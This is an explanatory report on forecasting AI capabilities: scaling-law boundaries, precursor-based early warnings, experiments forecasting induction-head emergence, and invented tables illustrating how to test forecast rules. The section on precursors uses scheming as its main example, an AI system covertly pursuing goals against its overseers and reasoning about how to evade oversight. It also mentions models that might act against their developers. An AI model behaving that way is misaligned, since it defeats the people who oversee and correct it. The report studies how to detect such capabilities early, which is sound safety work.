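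The coverage error stayed below two points on four of the six tasks. But in mathematical reasoning the boundary kept rising, so an old one would underestimate what newer models could achieve with the same pretraining compute. This fits the view that developers have improved models' mathematical reasoning mainly through training after pretraining. A small coverage error is also little help in predicting any single model's score, because a model could score far below the boundary without counting as an error.

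Forecasts also become less reliable as the gap between the weak and strong models grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested this by predicting the results of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained on 300 billion tokens, using only models trained with less compute. The fit gradually added models closer to the target's compute. The forecasts were useful only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of that compute. Without them, the error grew and the fitted equation became unreliable. The test covered one target model and one benchmark, so the hundredfold limit may not apply elsewhere.

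Small models also often score zero on a hard benchmark, which leaves no trend to fit. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with this by giving models hints. The researchers fit one equation to a family's smallest models at every level of hinting, then use it to predict how the larger models will do without hints. Their equations fit closely when they include all the models, but the accuracy of the forecasts has to be judged by the error on the larger models left out of the fit.

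### The case for precursor capabilities

Developers and governments want to know that a dangerous capability is coming before any model has it. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose breaking each dangerous capability into precursor capabilities and watching for those. They define a precursor as a simpler "but for" skill, without which the later one is impossible. For example, a thief emptying a vault needs locksmithing, which requires skill with tools, which requires being able to hold them. The idea comes from event trees, the diagrams nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could develop.

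Pistillo and Stix's main example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with those of the people overseeing it. The earliest precursors include reasoning about itself and about the fact that others can affect it. Later precursors are reasoning about others' oversight and the need to evade or undermine it, then pursuing goals covertly, and then doing so under strong oversight. They base this order on logic rather than measurements of models, and offer it only as an illustration. They want developers to tell government AI safety institutes about each precursor as soon as internal tests find it, before releasing the model.

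Companies' safety policies name levels of capability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) argues that these levels are often vague. For example, OpenAI's 2023 policy referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with dangerous weapons, which observers could reasonably interpret differently. Pistillo proposes building the policies on precursors. Standards bodies would agree on a list of precursors that every company would test for, and a company that found one would have to pause unless it could make a solid case that its system was safe.

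The main objection is that researchers understand capabilities too poorly, and capabilities develop too fast, for such a list to be accurate. An international standard usually takes about three years to write. Pistillo replies that experts could work through an industry group, starting with the precursors they already agree on and adding others later. This deals with the delay better than with the inaccuracy, since experts can agree on a precursor that turns out to be unnecessary.

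Even if the list is correct and B needs A, we can firmly conclude only that a model without A doesn't have B. A model that has A may still be a long way from B, just as most people can hold tools but few can break into a vault. The absence of a basic precursor is therefore reassuring, but its presence gives little warning that B is near. Advanced precursors give better warning but leave less time to respond.

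### How warnings fail

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept that some capabilities probably come in a predictable order. For example, a model will likely manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that nobody can yet rigorously show that a precursor is necessary, or predict how much more training a model needs to get from the precursor to the dangerous capability. They add that evaluators have no track record of accurate forecasts, and may not see enough generations of models to build one.

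In their research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) likewise say it is unclear whether precursors will always precede and predict dangerous capabilities. All three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the agenda favours an international halt to frontier AI development. But the doubt about precursors doesn't depend on that position, since Liu and colleagues found that even simple composite tasks sometimes emerged before their parts.

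Suppose that evaluators test every release for precursor A and dangerous capability B. Here are three invented histories:

| Release | Warning works | B arrives by another route | A and B arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | neither | neither |
| 2 | A | neither | neither |
| 3 | A | B | A and B |
| 4 | A and B | B | A and B |

In the second history, A was never necessary for B. Suppose that B is solving long calculations and A is multiplying large numbers without tools. If a developer gives a model the ability to write and run programs, the model can do the calculations while still failing the multiplication test. Evaluators who had seen only models without tools would have found no exceptions, so A would have looked like a sensible precursor.

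In the third history, A may really be necessary for B, and the model may have learned it first. But it learned both within one training run, so tests of finished models couldn't show the order. Whether this happens depends on how much more training compute B takes than A and on how often evaluators run tests. Suppose B takes three times as much training compute as A, and each release uses ten times as much as the one before. If A is equally likely to appear anywhere on a logarithmic scale between two releases, the chance that some release has A but not B is log 3 / log 10, or about 48%. Evaluators who tested a model each time its training compute doubled would always run at least one test after A appeared and before B did.

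Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that frequent testing may not be enough, because a capability and the one expected to follow it may both come from a third factor and appear at the same time. Better training methods can also take a model from the first capability to the second without any increase in compute, so evaluators who time their tests by compute alone may test too late.

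A test can also miss a precursor that the model already has. In CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of one common type of flaw. When another project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Evaluators who took the first result as evidence that the model lacked the precursor would have been wrong.

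The harm from a late warning depends on the danger. If the danger is that people will misuse a model, the developer can still discover the capability after training and decide not to release the model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that discovering it after training may be too late for a model that could act against its developers, because training it and using it inside the company could already be dangerous.

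### Forecasting emergence during training

Researchers can use checkpoints to watch for a precursor during a training run and forecast when the later capability will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, preprint, July 2026) tests this with induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a text has mentioned "Marla Quist", a model with this ability will predict "Quist" after the next "Marla".

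Researchers know roughly how transformers continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They use attention heads, which are components that look back at earlier text. A previous-token head records which token came just before each token, and an induction head uses these records to find what followed the current token last time. The forecast uses the formation of the previous-token head as a precursor of this ability.

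Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. Another 15 models could not learn induction, because ten were trained without repeated sequences and five had only one layer. With these 15, Howe could count false alarms, which is impossible if every model eventually learns induction.

The alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. Induction counted as emerged when the model's advantage at predicting repeated text reached a fixed level in two successive tests. In the 30 ordinary runs, induction emerged after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The alarm came first every time, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. Runs with earlier alarms also tended to learn induction earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977). None of the 15 blocked models set off the alarm.

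The lead time matters as much as the correlation. A rule based on training loss ranked the 30 runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it was detecting induction as it appeared rather than forecasting it.

Howe turned the alarm into a forecast that induction would emerge 825 to 1,125 steps later. Before the three blind tests in the table, Howe published the rule and then ran it once on new models:

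| Test | Forecasts that were correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, seeds not used to set the interval | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Blind: wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Blind: new artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Blind: new learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The rule was revised because the gap turned out to vary in length. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, made the gap 2.27 times as long. Halving the amount of text per step had a similar effect. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to emergence, so the revised rule multiplies the alarm time by between 1.11 and 1.36. For an alarm at step 5,000, it forecasts emergence between steps 5,550 and 6,800. That interval is 1,250 steps wide instead of 300, so five correct forecasts out of five are less impressive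 than the first two blind results.

To defeat the alarm, Howe also designed a language in which looking at the previous token helps a model even if it never learns induction. The previous-token head formed in all ten blocked models, causing a false alarm in each. The head may still have been just as necessary for induction, but its formation no longer indicated that induction was coming. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour, produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten ordinary runs, the order of its alarms exactly matched the order in which induction emerged, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

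Howe reports no false alarms in a total of 33 blocked runs, with the stricter rule applied where it was needed. That is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The three blocked runs in each of the first two blind tests provide very little evidence on their own.

Separate experiments on grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training examples, had more failures. One signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed a confirmation test, because it was mostly detecting changes Howe had made to the training. Howe also found that the alarm with the fewest false alarms under ordinary conditions gave no advance warning when the training method changed. A developer who tuned an alarm on one generation of models might therefore get no warning from it in the next.

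In larger public models, Howe found that the previous-token head appeared before induction in all seven training runs, which came from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 families. This supports the order but can't test the forecasts of timing, because the five Pythia runs all acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens and each set-up had only one run.

Howe says the method isn't established for frontier models. Most worrying capabilities have no known precursor inside the model, and a developer usually has one large training run and no blocked runs to compare it with. A change in the training method could also alter the gap, and nobody knows why the alarm comes at about 84% of the way. All the timing results are for one simple capability in models small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. Howe suggests that laboratories build a collection of blocked runs, which would at least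 let them measure how often an alarm is false.

### Testing a forecast on later systems

Forecasts about released models need similar checks. A researcher can judge one as follows:

1. Write down the rule, the passing scores and what counts as a success before looking at the test results.
2. Fit the rule only to systems released before a cutoff date.
3. Test it on systems released after that date.
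4. Keep whole families out of the fit, so that the rule can't succeed by recognising a sibling.
5. Count false alarms as well as hits.
6. Make the same forecasts by simply extending the trend, and compare.

Suppose a researcher claims that a high score on A predicts that a family's next release will pass B, where the passing score is 50%. The invented data come from families P and Q for 2024 and from five other families for 2025. Each row is a release that has not yet passed B.

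In the 2024 data, the releases that came just before a pass scored at least 60% on A and the others scored lower, so the precursor rule warns when A is at least 60%. The trend rule uses only scores on B, which rose by an average of 26 points from one release to the next in 2024. It adds 26 to the current B score and warns if the total is at least 50.

| Year | Family and release | A | B | B in next release | Precursor rule | Trend rule |
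|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | P, first | 30 | 5 | 20 | correctly silent | correctly silent |
| 2024 | P, second | 62 | 20 | 58 | hit | miss |
| 2024 | Q, first | 40 | 10 | 25 | correctly silent | correctly silent |
| 2024 | Q, second | 66 | 25 | 61 | hit | hit |
| 2025 | R, first | 35 | 12 | 30 | correctly silent | correctly silent |
| 2025 | R, second | 64 | 30 | 57 | hit | hit |
| 2025 | S, first | 61 | 8 | 15 | false alarm | correctly silent |
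| 2025 | S, second | 72 | 15 | 22 | false alarm | correctly silent |
| 2025 | T, first | 25 | 10 | 28 | correctly silent | correctly silent |
| 2025 | T, second | 38 | 28 | 63 | miss | hit |
| 2025 | U, first | 30 | 6 | 54 | miss | miss |
| 2025 | V, first | 66 | 10 | 55 | hit | miss |

The precursor rule is right in all four cases from 2024, and the trend rule in three. In 2025, each rule predicts two of the four passes, but the precursor rule also gives a false alarm in two of the four cases where no pass followed, while the trend rule gives none. Because the precursor rule gives a warning half the time whether or not B follows, its warnings carry no information in the 2025 data.

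The misses have different causes. Family T passes B with a low score on A, so it reached B by another route. Family U goes from low scores on both to passing both in one release. The precursor rule catches family V, which the trend rule misses. Warning whenever either rule does would catch three of the four passes, but that would be a new rule and would need to be tested on new data.

Fixing the threshold in advance also matters. Raising it from 60% to 62% would still fit every case from 2024 and remove one of the false alarms in 2025. A researcher who made this change after seeing the results could report a more accurate rule even though the original forecast was no better.

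Eight cases are too few to settle which rule is better. A rule that gave false alarms a quarter of the time would have about a 32% chance of giving none in four independent cases. Both of the precursor rule's false alarms come from family S, so they may reflect one peculiarity of that family rather than two separate failures.

The same data can test a forecast of scores. The straight line that best predicts the next score on B from the current score on A in 2024 is 1.23A − 19.8. Its predictions are off by about 2 points on average for the four cases used to fit it, but by 24 points for the new families. Adding 26 to the current score on B gives predictions that are off by 13 points for the new families.
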